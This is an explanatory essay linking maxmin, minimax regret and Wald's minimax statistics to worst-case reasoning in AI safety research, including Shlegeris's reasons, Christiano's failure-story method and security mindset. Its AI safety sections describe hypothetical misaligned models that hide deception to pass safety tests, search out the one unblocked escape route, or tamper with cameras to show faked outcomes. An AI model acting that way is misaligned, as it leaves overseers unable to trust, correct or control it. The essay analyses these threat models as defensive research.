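# Worst-case reasoning about agents in AI safety research and in robust decision theory

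## What worst-case reasoning is and what is disputed

Worst-case reasoning means choosing under uncertainty by judging each option by its worst possible outcome rather than its average one. Statisticians, economists and control engineers have built theories on it since the 1940s, when the statistician Abraham Wald gave it a mathematical form. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, also use it, and often ask whether an AI system would stay safe even if it worked against the people overseeing it.

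In a simple example, a decision-maker must choose option A or option B before learning which of three states of the world holds.

| | State 1 (probability 0.49) | State 2 (probability 0.49) | State 3 (probability 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| Option B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who maximizes expected value multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. Option A comes to 4.9 + 4.9 − 2 = 7.8 and option B comes to 2, so they choose A.

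Under the *maxmin* rule, the decision-maker ignores the probabilities, finds the lowest payoff for each option, and chooses the option whose lowest payoff is highest. The lowest payoffs are −100 for A and 2 for B, so the rule selects B. If the table listed losses, the same rule would select the option with the smallest maximum loss, and statisticians would call it *minimax*.

A third rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's *regret* in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. In states 1 and 2 the best payoff is 10, so A's regret is 0 and B's is 8. In state 3 the best payoff is 2, so A's regret is 102 and B's is 0. The rule again picks B, because its largest regret is 8 and A's is 102.

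Maxmin and minimax regret agree here only because the loss is so large. If the loss were −3 instead of −100, maxmin would still select B, because B's worst payoff is 2 and A's is −3. Minimax regret would select A, because A's largest regret would be 5 and B's would still be 8. The rules would differ because regret includes the gains forgone by choosing B, while maxmin compares only the worst payoffs.

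The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed one of the rules between the extremes in 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that it is meant for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. The decision-maker puts a weight η on an option's worst payoff and the remaining weight on its best. Option A then scores 10 − 110η, which beats B as long as η is below about 0.073. An expected-value maximizer would switch to B when the probability of state 3 reached the same threshold. In this table, then, a weight on the worst case has the same effect as a pessimistic probability, and much depends on whether anyone has grounds for a probability like 0.02.

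Economists use the term *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, for uncertainty without a single probability distribution. The second name comes from Frank Knight, who distinguished such uncertainty from ordinary risk. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes people who can list the bad outcomes of an action but know little or nothing about how likely each one is. It says some problems raised by AI may be examples, and presents maxmin as the tempting response.

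### The four parts of a worst-case argument

Two people who both say they assume the worst can mean quite different things. To compare their arguments, a reader needs to know what the decision-maker chooses, which possibilities count, who picks the bad case and when, and how the result is scored.

The choice is whatever the decision-maker controls. In the table, it is a row. In AI safety, it might be a training method, a monitoring scheme or a limit on what a system may do.

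The *uncertainty set* is the list of possibilities over which the decision-maker takes the worst case. In the table it has three members, the three states, but its members can also be probability distributions. Suppose the decision-maker knows only that the probability of state 3 lies between 0 and 0.05. The worst expected value of A is then 4.5, and A still beats B. If the upper limit rises to 0.10, the worst expected value of A drops to −1 and B wins, although no payoff has changed. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) gives the general result that expanding the set can lower the worst-case value of a decision or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Much of the answer therefore depends on how the set is chosen. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, similarly argued that assuming the worst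 about everything usually makes a machine learning problem impossible, so a researcher has to decide which of the many facets of the environment to treat as hostile.

In the older theories, the worst member of the set is usually picked by *nature*, an imagined opponent with no goals of its own. Nature can be purely a device for deriving guarantees. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* uses an adversarial perturbation this way for scientific settings, without assuming that any adversary exists. The worst case also depends on whether the opponent chooses before or after seeing the decision. If one guard watches two doors, a burglar who sees where the guard stands gets in every time, but a burglar who must commit to a door before the guard tosses a coin to choose one gets in half the time.

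The score can be a payoff, a regret or a mixture such as Hurwicz's, and the choice can determine whether a problem is solvable. Another commenter on Shlegeris's post observed that good worst-case predictions are impossible in machine learning, but that low worst-case regret is a sensible goal. Economists also use regret. For example, *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) applies minimax regret to a decision-maker who learns from data of unknown quality.

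All four parts appear in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), in which two economists model delegation to an AI. A designer has to decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it fails, and not treating is worth 0. The designer can let an AI select the patients but does not know whether the AI shares the designer's aim.

- **The choice.** The designer sets the share of patients to treat and limits how informative the AI's data about them, such as scans or genetic markers, can be.
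- **The uncertainty set.** It holds every statistical relationship between the data and treatment success that fits the known success rate and the designer's limits. The AI's objective is uncertain too.
- **Who picks, and when.** The designer commits first. Nature then picks the relationship, and the AI, which knows what nature picked, selects the patients.
- **The score.** The designer uses Hurwicz's mixture of the best and the worst result.

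Suppose a treatment works for 4/9 of the patients in a group, and a designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the designer lets the AI use unlimited data and has it treat 4/9 of the group, an aligned AI can treat exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. A misaligned AI can use the same data to treat only patients who do not benefit, for a payoff of −4/9. The weighted score is −1/9, which is worse than treating nobody.

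The designer can improve on this by choosing data under which every category of patient has a success rate of at least one third, and by treating only 1/6 of the group. The best case is then 1/6, the worst case is −1/18, and the weighted score is 1/36, slightly better than doing without the AI. A designer who considered only the worst case would gain nothing from this and would give the AI no influence.

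### Assuming the worst about an AI, and an AI that assumes the worst

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, people assume the worst about an AI system. In much of the safety literature, researchers make the same assumption about a *misaligned system*, one that pursues aims its designers did not intend. Fudenberg and Liang stress that such a system need not be malicious or deceptive. It may have learned from a *proxy*, a measured objective that stands in for what the designers want. For example, a company that cannot measure whether readers are satisfied might train a system to collect clicks instead.

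Their formal model is harsher than this description, because the misaligned AI in it tries to make the designer's payoff as low as possible, whereas a system that chases clicks does not aim to make readers miserable. The harsher assumption is useful in practice because a limit on the damage from an AI that is trying to do harm also limits the damage from an AI with any other aim and the same options. The drawback is that the designer may give up real benefits to guard against an AI that is not actually hostile.

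Other researchers study AI systems that themselves make decisions by assuming the worst about their environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that learn by trial and reward. These agents keep a set of possible ways to evaluate a plan, instead of averaging over hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent would. They choose the plan whose lowest value across the set is highest, which is maxmin again.

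*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives a numerical example of this kind. An artificial agent has to cross a bridge and does not know whether another agent is benign or adversarial. Sprinting is worth 99 if the other agent is benign and −1001 if it is adversarial, in which case the sprinter falls. Crawling always gets the agent across and is worth 80. The agent subtracts a penalty for ambiguity from the value of each option, and switches from crawling to sprinting once its confidence that the other agent is benign passes about 98.3 percent.

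Plain expected value gives the same threshold, because the penalty is the same for both actions and cancels when the agent compares them. Pessimism changes a decision only when it lowers the value of one option more than another. Here, at even odds, the penalty lowers the value of crawling to about −682, even though crawling never fails, but the agent's choice stays the same.

Neither use of worst-case reasoning guarantees the other, though people often confuse them. A system that has learned to maximize clicks and follows maxmin toward its environment will secure a good worst case for clicks, but its designers may be no safer. Conversely, overseers can assume the worst about a system that only maximizes expected value.

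### The charge of rediscovery and the reply

The resemblance between the two literatures invites the charge that AI safety research has rediscovered known theory and given it new names. On this view, the overseers are the decision-maker, the AI's hidden options are the uncertainty set, and the misaligned AI is an agent in the role of nature. Asking whether a system would stay safe if it worked against its overseers then amounts to asking for its maxmin value. If that is right, safety researchers could save work by adopting eighty years of theorems, along with the known objections to them.

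The published criticism is more general. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that people worried about extinction from AI had rejected the safety practices of other engineering fields wholesale, and called this one of the dumbest mistakes that such a smart group had ever made. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend) often lacks the formal guarantees and worst-case robustness that control theory could supply. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, contrasts a culture in AI of building first and patching later with control theory, where the mathematics must come before construction. Critics of agent foundations, the branch of safety research that studies idealized agents mathematically, similarly complain that it engages too little with earlier work.

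None of these critics accuses safety researchers of reinventing maxmin. Perrier makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the field has too little worst-case theory. Recht does not simply advocate for the older discipline either. He says that robust control is seldom taught, and that real robustness comes more from engineering expertise than from mathematical rigor. The specific charge about worst-case reasoning is therefore a reconstruction from these general complaints and the similarity of the formulas.

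Some safety researchers knew of the older work. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022) that the theory behind infra-Bayesian agents brings in concepts used mostly by decision theorists and economists. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares examined the rule of maximizing minimum expected utility under its established name and rejected it. These examples don't settle whether the safety versions add anything to the borrowed ideas.

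The usual reply is that safety researchers ask different questions because their opponent is a capable optimizer produced by the designers' own training. Capability matters because it increases *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly a search selects options that score high on its objective. A rare flaw is a much larger worry when something is searching for it than when it would only be found by chance. Shlegeris therefore does not find it reassuring that only a few of an AI's possible actions would be disastrous.

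In the payoff table, the probability of 0.02 for state 3 makes sense if chance picks the column. Suppose instead that with some probability a hostile system picks the column after seeing the row, and that otherwise the stated odds apply. The hostile system always responds to option A by picking the column that pays −100. Once the probability of facing such a system passes about 5.4 percent, A has a lower expected value than B.

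A defender of the older theories can accept all of this, since under maxmin the opponent always moves second and finds the −100. Economists have gone further and modeled the opponent as an agent with its own aims. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) design rules for uncertain technologies. The rules keep their guarantees when an adversary chooses how the regulated party learns and what it wants. Fudenberg and Liang include a misaligned AI in such a model.

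So the reply has to rest on more than hostility, and its second half concerns where the opponent comes from. Unlike a statistician, who does not build nature, AI developers build the system they worry about, using a search whose results they do not fully understand. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, warn that any search over a space rich enough to contain agents may turn up an agent with goals of its own, and that such an agent has a reason to look aligned. They also describe an agent that designs a more intelligent successor. The designer holds all the power because it decides what to build, but the successor may see possibilities that the designer cannot.

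In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes replies to Achiam that engineers of bridges and sensors know exactly what the device must do and in which conditions. He argues that nobody could write such a specification for an artificial general intelligence (an AI with the full range of human abilities) that founds and runs a new kind of company, because its value lies in doing what nobody has thought of yet. Byrnes calls the engineers' practices the bare minimum for getting a system to work the first time in a new situation, but says that nobody yet knows how to apply them to such an AI.

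The disagreement is about whether anyone can specify an uncertainty set that includes everything a capable system might do, even if it also includes more. If so, the old theorems apply unchanged, and the remaining work is to choose the set well. Otherwise, a maxmin guarantee covers only the possibilities people thought to include, and a system that searches hard may find one they left out.

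## The reasons safety researchers give for assuming the worst

The reason for assuming the worst partly determines which possibilities belong in the uncertainty set. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris separates five reasons and argues that safety researchers often confuse them, as he did until shortly before writing the post. Mary Phuong, who discussed it with him, suggested sorting the reasons by asking when people should believe that things will go badly, and when they should work on the cases where things go badly, whether or not those cases are likely.

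The distinction matters most when someone objects that a scenario is far-fetched, because each reason calls for a different answer.

| Reason | Belief or choice of work | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|---|
| A capable opponent is searching for failures | Belief | Such actions are rare, but the opponent selects for them. |
| Most of the available options are bad | Belief | The outcome is likely, so the argument should be about how common bad options are. |
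| A general solution is worth more | Choice | It may never happen, but a solution for this case also covers milder ones. |
| Effort counts most in harder cases | Choice | It is worse than expected, but work on it changes the odds most. |
| Many unlikely failures add up | Mostly choice | This one probably won't happen, but it is still worth preventing. |

One reviewer complained that the post lists replies without explaining how the reasons differ. Phuong's questions provide much of that explanation. Evidence that the bad case is improbable counts against believing in it, but someone choosing what to work on can accept that evidence and still work on the bad case.

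### Beliefs about what will happen

If an unaligned AI proposes actions and ten smart people check them for hidden traps, Shlegeris expects the AI to find a harmful action that all ten miss. Blocking some of the AI's strategies achieves little, because it can use one that remains. A critic who finds this far-fetched has to show that nothing is selecting for harm, that no harmful action exists, or that the harmful actions are too hard for the AI to find.

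Things can also go badly without an opponent if most of the options are bad. Shlegeris's example is an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that training has more ways to arrive at a deceptive system than at a robustly aligned one. The argument does not assume that training searches for deceptive systems.

Shlegeris thinks researchers often mix up these two beliefs when they discuss training. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its measured error. Because it selects for low error rather than harm, a misaligned model that could pass training matters only in proportion to how often training produces such models. If half of the models that training might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would also be a half.

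For example, if one in 1,000 of the models that training might produce is misaligned, and chance determines which one the developers get, they run a one-in-1,000 risk of getting a misaligned model. Now suppose training has produced a misaligned model, and the developers have blocked 999 of the 1,000 ways it could escape their control. The model chooses its own actions and can search for the remaining way, so it may be almost certain to escape.

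The developers' own tests can change the odds that a model is misaligned. If 1 percent of models are misaligned and hide it well enough to pass every safety test, while half of the aligned models fail by accident, then about 2 percent of the models that pass are misaligned. The deciding factor is still how common misaligned models are, but among the models left after all the selection.

Shlegeris added to his list another reason for pessimism that Ryan Greenblatt suggested, which is that people's plans tend to be too optimistic. This is also a belief about what will happen, but it supports lowering expectations in general, not assuming the worst case.

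### Choices of where to work

A researcher can also study a bad case without expecting it. Cryptographers who design a method of private communication assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening. A method that works under this assumption also works in every easier situation, and if they cannot find one, they learn that users need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out. Shlegeris gives a similar example from AI safety. Researchers working on one kind of adversarial training, which exposes a model's failures during training, assume that they have no tools for reading the model's internal workings. They expect to have some, but they want a method that does not depend on them. Shlegeris defends such assumptions only until someone shows that they make the problem impossible.

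The argument from marginal effort can be stated mathematically. Suppose the probability of success, *p*, is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of the gap between researchers' progress and the problem's difficulty. The slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01 or *p* = 0.99. The same small amount of progress therefore raises the probability of success about 25 times as much at *p* = 0.5 as at either extreme.

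People who think catastrophe is unlikely should therefore work on cases worse than they expect, and those who think it is likely should work on better ones. Neither group should choose the very worst case, because extra work changes almost nothing there. Shlegeris finds the pessimist's version of this argument in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the dialogue, a security expert thinks a careless project is so unlikely to succeed that small improvements to its security are not worth her time.

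The last reason applies when many separate things all have to go right. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the people who label training data and poison the data, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39 percent. Someone can therefore doubt every individual scenario and still think that some people should spend time preventing them.

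### The precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers have assumed a well-informed opponent since the nineteenth century. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six design rules for military ciphers. His second rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if its design falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can change it easily. Claude Shannon later expressed the principle as "the enemy knows the system". The assumption is pessimistic but practical, since armies do lose equipment and people to the other side.

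Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, takes a similar view of the opponent's strategy. An attacker acts after the designer has finished and will try things the designer did not foresee, so Goldreich sees little sense in assuming anything about the attacker's strategy. He accepts only assumptions about the attacker's computing power. He also thinks it infeasible to list every undesirable situation, so he recommends that designers describe an ideal system that does what they want, and then prove that the real system behaves like it.

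The definition of *semantic security*, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in 1982, avoids listing attacks in this way. It requires that an encrypted message give an attacker with limited computing power practically no information about the original except its length. An equivalent definition takes the form of a game:

1. The attacker receives the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages.
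2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
3. A referee tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

The scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can do noticeably better than guessing at random. If a scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, the attacker can encrypt both messages and compare the results. A secure scheme must therefore use randomness, a requirement that designers could easily miss.

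According to *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004), cryptographers before 1982 could gain confidence in a scheme only when smart people failed to find an attack. Goldwasser and Micali could prove that their scheme met a definition, semantic security, provided that a certain computation was hard. But nobody has proved that the required kind of hard computation exists, and Goldreich says that the only justification for assuming it does is the shared belief of many researchers. Semantic security also doesn't cover attackers who can get messages of their choice decrypted, and many schemes that satisfy it fail against them.

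Rogaway explains why cryptographers accept definitions that give an attacker unrealistic power. One definition for block ciphers, which encrypt data in blocks of fixed size, lets the attacker request the encryption of any block. He defends this definition because ciphers in common use seem to meet it and designers can build provably good systems from ciphers that do. AI safety researchers could use the same defense only if their pessimistic assumptions also led to methods that work.

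### Security mindset

Yudkowsky takes the term *security mindset* from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier's *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008) contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail.

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), another fictional dialogue, Yudkowsky divides this mindset into two skills. The easier one, *ordinary paranoia*, is imagining attacks and blocking them, and the harder one is removing assumptions that might be false.

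His main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone might read the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. They could hide seven keys in seven places, but an attacker who can read two of them can probably read them all. Someone with the deeper skill stores only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever a user types and compares the result with the stored hash. The system stays secure even if an attacker reads the file.

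Yudkowsky also recommends writing down why a system is safe and replacing hopeful statements with factual ones, so that anyone can judge whether they believe each claim. For example, "Nobody can guess the password" becomes the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (about 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities) and that no attacker can try more than a trillion guesses. If both are true, the chance of a correct guess is below one in 1,000. The limit on guesses rests on further claims, such as one attempt per second on each connection, fewer than 300,000 connections and less than a month of trying, which together allow about 0.8 trillion guesses.

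Yudkowsky applies the same approach to AI. A developer might worry that a system will improve itself overnight, too fast for anyone to notice. Yudkowsky would have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves, rather than trust an estimate of how fast it could improve. He would also let it use only methods that an operator has approved, instead of relying on the operator to forbid dangerous ones in time. More generally, he argues that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something.

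Yudkowsky thinks the argument depends on something selecting for unusual states, which need not be an intelligent enemy. Scott Garrabrant develops this point in *Optimization Amplifies*. A system that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them cause trouble, random inputs will never hit one in practice, but a search may find one.

The deeper skill has a known solution for passwords, but Yudkowsky has no equivalent for AI. His best attempt at a factual safety claim is that training will stay within a region of possible networks, none of which can work out how to kill the programmer. He admits that this claim still needs breaking down. A developer who could establish even the weaker claim that bad models are very rare would already have most of what Shlegeris asks for.

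### Christiano's method of telling failure stories

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned worst-case reasoning into a research procedure. In Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), the aim is to avoid *egregious misalignment*, which means an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He looks for training algorithms that avoid this however the facts about neural networks turn out, and that remain competitive with less careful methods. The procedure runs as follows:

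1. Propose an algorithm.
2. Tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or becomes uncompetitive.
3. Add detail to the story. Discard it if it contradicts known facts, or if it violates an assumption about the world that seems reasonable to make explicit.
4. If the story survives, repair or replace the algorithm and return to step 2.

His first example is an AI that learns from human feedback. One model predicts what cameras will show after the AI takes an action. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for plans that lead to highly rated videos.

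In the failure story, the predictive model represents the world more accurately than people do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model represents but people cannot see. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a fiction that looks better than any real outcome. The search selects such a plan because it gets a high rating. To check the story, Christiano adds details, such as an email that looks innocent but enlists an outside attacker. He thinks this kind of failure is likely eventually, though far from certain. He rejects the algorithm because, for his purposes, the failure only has to be plausible.

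One repair is to train AI assistants to point out consequences people would miss. In Christiano's next story, the AI finds its model of the world through a search too large to split into pieces that assistants can check, so people still cannot verify its predictions about events off camera. A second repair is to search only for models that people can understand. In response, Christiano imagined a model that simulates individual atoms and reads the camera data directly off the simulation, without connecting atoms to anything people care about. This story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But the problem returned when he changed the story to a model that merely uses concepts unfamiliar to people.

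Christiano guessed that there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy for which he and others could tell no plausible failure story. He based this largely on intuition, and on his experience that researchers often either solve theoretical problems or learn why they cannot. He would also count a clear explanation of why alignment is impossible in the worst case as a success. For a strategy that survived, he expects at best convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, rather than a proof of safety. This is close to how Rogaway describes cryptography before 1982.

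Christiano acknowledges a large difference from theoretical computer science, where the worst case might be a particular graph (a network of points and links) on which an algorithm runs slowly. A theorist can specify every point and link in that graph, but nobody can specify a story about the world so completely. He thinks the difference is usually one of degree, since theorists also begin with vague hard cases and rarely write out the whole graph. He adds that before early cryptographers had exact definitions, they told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret.

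A commenter on the post compared the method with a known way to solve problems of the form "find a proposal that works in every case". A program makes a proposal, looks for a case that breaks it, adds that case to a list, and finds a new proposal that handles the whole list. The list is the uncertainty set, and it grows by one counterexample at a time. The program can stop once it establishes that no counterexample remains, whereas Christiano can stop only when people can't think of any more stories, so a failure that nobody imagines never enters the set.

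Researchers have also described the method as a game in which a Builder makes proposals and a Breaker looks for counterexamples. The game comes from a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Abram Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, treats the game as cooperative, because both players want a plan that works, and uses it to explain Yudkowsky's security mindset. The Builder needs a sound argument for safety with few assumptions, each as plausible as possible.

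Most of Christiano's stories are about which model training will produce. If Shlegeris is right about training, the possibility of a bad model does not show that training is likely to produce one. The method therefore makes more sense as a search for a general solution than as a forecast. This makes the guess of 25 to 50 percent important, because such a search is worthwhile only if a general solution might exist or if researchers would learn something from its absence.

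### Objections to the method

Several commenters asked Christiano what counts as plausible. One pointed out that a loose standard allows anything physically possible, while a strict one reduces the method to planning for typical cases. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave a story that seems to defeat every algorithm. In it, the designers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule that works in all the circumstances they considered, and the rule fails when the overlooked one occurs.

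Christiano replied that he starts from stories like this but then asks what about the rule and the circumstance leads the AI to kill people. He keeps adding detail and drops the story if it becomes contradictory. Since he could never fill in a billion parameters one by one, he stops after a limited number of steps and accepts the story as plausible if it is still consistent. He conceded that this takes judgment. Shah said he did not think he could apply the method himself, which is a serious problem for a method that other researchers are supposed to use.

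Cryptographers faced a similar difficulty in defining security. The textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* warns that people have different intuitions about what is secure, and that even one person may have several. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan 1986) compared three very different formal definitions, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Andrew Yao. Rogaway reports that Goldwasser and Micali proved their definition of privacy equivalent to alternatives that looked very different. Such equivalences suggest that the informal idea had a definite meaning all along. Christiano believes there is a precise problem behind his informal one too, but he has no similar result to support this.

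Wei Dai, another commenter, had become much more pessimistic because of the comparison with cryptography, and asked why Christiano had not. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe the attacks that a security proof leaves open, and that practical systems fail mainly because people give security a low priority. He also doubted the comparison, since alignment is more about not creating an adversary than about defeating one.

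Alex Turner raised a different objection in a comment on Demski's post, arguing that researchers who keep accepting speculative dangers end up exploring a tiny and contorted part of the space of solutions. In his example, a network first learns by imitating human data and then receives a reward for approaching a diamond. A Breaker points out that the reward also fits an AI that wants to control the reward signal, and concludes that simple reinforcement learning will not work. Turner conjectures that the network will not yet represent its own training in detail, so the early rewards may attach to the idea of a diamond instead. He would rather run experiments to learn which training conditions produce which result.

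Demski replied that the Builder can make this argument and can test an assumption. Players can also return to ideas they had set aside. Not every counterexample has to defeat a plan. If a plan needs at least one head from ten coin tosses, it fails about once in 1,000 times, which may be too often if failure would be catastrophic. With billions of tosses, failure is so unlikely that the Breaker's objection no longer matters.

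Turner accepted that he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, not its ideal form. He and Demski still disagreed about evidence. Demski doubted that observations of current networks would carry over to much more capable ones, and suspected that a large enough network already contains parts that model its training. Turner answered that many other motives could form early in training, and that Demski's argument would rule out every possible training objective.

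Turner's objection applies most strongly when any counterexample, however improbable, is enough to reject a plan. Shlegeris's point about frequency supports Turner on questions about what training produces. Demski's coin example is no longer strict worst-case reasoning, because it allows probabilities.

### Schneier's case against worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, published two years after his essay on the security mindset, Schneier (2010) attacked the habit of imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. The two essays are compatible, since people can look for ways a system might fail and still ask how likely each one is.

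Schneier argues that worst-case thinking leaves out benefits and unfairly requires supporters of an action to prove that disaster is impossible. He also says it rewards ignorance, because people focus on what they can imagine instead of what they know. Finally, he says it can support either side of a dispute. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without the plant a power shortage might lead to social collapse.

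Maxmin avoids this last problem in principle, because it compares the worst result of building the plant with the worst result of not building it. The rule still ignores benefits and probabilities, so Schneier's other objections still apply. They matter much more when someone uses a bad scenario to decide whether a company may release a system than when a researcher studies the same scenario to find a general solution. The researcher makes no claim about how likely the scenario is and risks mainly wasted effort.

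Believing that a capable opponent is searching for failures does not by itself answer Schneier's criticism. He was writing largely about terrorism, where the opponents are real and hostile, and he still thought people gave rare attacks far too much weight. Hostility therefore justifies planning for the worst only if the opponent can also find the worst option and carry it out.

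## Minimax statistics and robust Bayesian analysis

In Abraham Wald's theory of statistics, the opponent is nature, which, unlike Schneier's terrorists, has no aims of its own. Nature's move is whatever fact about the world the statistician does not know. Wald outlined the theory in 1939, connected it to John von Neumann's theory of games in 1945, and set it out in full in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950).

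One of Wald's examples is a buyer who receives a batch of manufactured units, an unknown proportion of which are defective. Inspecting every unit would cost too much, so the buyer inspects a sample and then accepts or rejects the batch. Before seeing any units, the buyer needs a *procedure*, a rule for how many units to inspect and what to decide after each possible result.

A *parameter* is an unknown number, such as the proportion of defective units. The values it might take form the *parameter space*, which is the uncertainty set in this theory. Wald takes as given the parameter space, the possible decisions, the loss from each decision at each parameter value, and the cost of collecting data.

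### Risk and the least favorable prior

The *risk* of a procedure at a parameter value is the expected loss from its decisions plus the expected cost of its data. Both expectations average over the possible samples while holding the parameter fixed, so a procedure has a separate risk for each parameter value.

Two procedures can sometimes be compared without knowing the true value. Suppose someone takes nine measurements with normally distributed errors to decide whether a quantity is below zero. A rule based on the average of the measurements does at least as well as one based on their median at every true value, and better at some. Wald calls a procedure *admissible* if no other procedure beats it in this way.

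More often, each procedure has the lower risk at some parameter values. A statistician who has a *prior*, a probability distribution over the parameter set before seeing the data, can average each procedure's risk over it and choose the procedure with the lowest average. This is the *Bayes procedure* for that prior. Wald thought that in many problems the prior doesn't exist or is unknown. The statistician can then choose a procedure by minimax, with risk as the loss.

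Wald described this choice as a game. The statistician picks a procedure and nature picks a parameter value, neither knowing the other's choice. The statistician's loss is the procedure's risk at that value. Nature may also pick at random, and the distribution it draws from is a prior. Each prior has a lowest average risk that any procedure can achieve, and the *least favorable prior* is the one for which this minimum is highest.

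Under fairly general conditions, the minimax procedure is the Bayes procedure for the least favorable prior, so a statistician who guards against the worst parameter value acts like one who believes a particular pessimistic prior. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so a procedure's maximum risk is at least as large as its average risk under any prior. If the best achievable average under some prior is 5, no procedure can have a maximum risk below 5. If the Bayes procedure for that prior has a maximum risk of 5, it is minimax.

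The conditions exclude some games with infinitely many moves. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Even if one player chooses at random, an opponent who knows the probabilities can name a number large enough to win almost every time, so neither player has a safe strategy. A milder version of this problem arises in statistics when a parameter can be any real number. A least favorable prior may not exist, so statisticians use a sequence of wider and wider priors instead.

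### Estimating a proportion from 100 trials

Let *X* be the number of successes in 100 independent trials with the same unknown probability of success, *θ*. The loss from an estimate is the square of its error. The usual estimate is the sample proportion, *X*/100. Its risk is *θ*(1 − *θ*)/100, which reaches its maximum of 0.0025 at *θ* = 0.5.

The minimax estimator, which Wald takes from Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, is (*X* + 5)/110. It pulls estimates toward one half. After 60 successes it gives 0.591 instead of 0.6, and after no successes it gives 0.045 instead of 0. Its risk has two parts:

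- The variance is 100*θ*(1 − *θ*)/110².
- The squared bias is (5 − 10*θ*)²/110², which equals [25 − 100*θ*(1 − *θ*)]/110².

When the two parts are added, the terms in *θ* cancel. The risk is 25/12,100, or about 0.00207, whatever *θ* is.

This estimator is minimax because it has constant risk and is also the Bayes procedure for a beta prior with both parameters equal to 5, a bell-shaped distribution centered on one half. Constant risk alone would not be enough. Using this prior is equivalent to adding five successes and five failures to the data. Since the risk is constant, the estimator's average risk under the prior equals its maximum risk. No other procedure has a lower average risk under this prior, so none can have a lower maximum.

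| True *θ* | Risk of *X*/100 | Risk of (*X* + 5)/110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.3 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.2 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 |
| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The sample proportion has lower risk than the minimax estimator when *θ* is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71, and its risk is many times lower when *θ* is near 0 or 1. Between 0.29 and 0.71, its risk is at most 21 percent higher. Someone estimating how often a reliable machine fails would therefore do much better with the sample proportion.

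The minimax estimator looks worse compared with the sample proportion as the number of trials grows. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, considers 100,000 trials. The minimax estimator's advantage is then only 0.64 percent when *θ* is one half, and it disappears once *θ* is about 0.04 away from one half. Savage calculates that anyone who assigns a probability below 0.84 to *θ* lying between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer the sample proportion, and concludes that minimax is at best a rule of thumb.

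For *n* trials, both parameters of the least favorable prior are √*n*/2, so the prior clusters more tightly around one half as the statistician plans more trials. A sensible belief about *θ* would not depend on the planned sample size. The prior puts its weight where *θ* would be hardest to estimate, regardless of where *θ* is likely to be.

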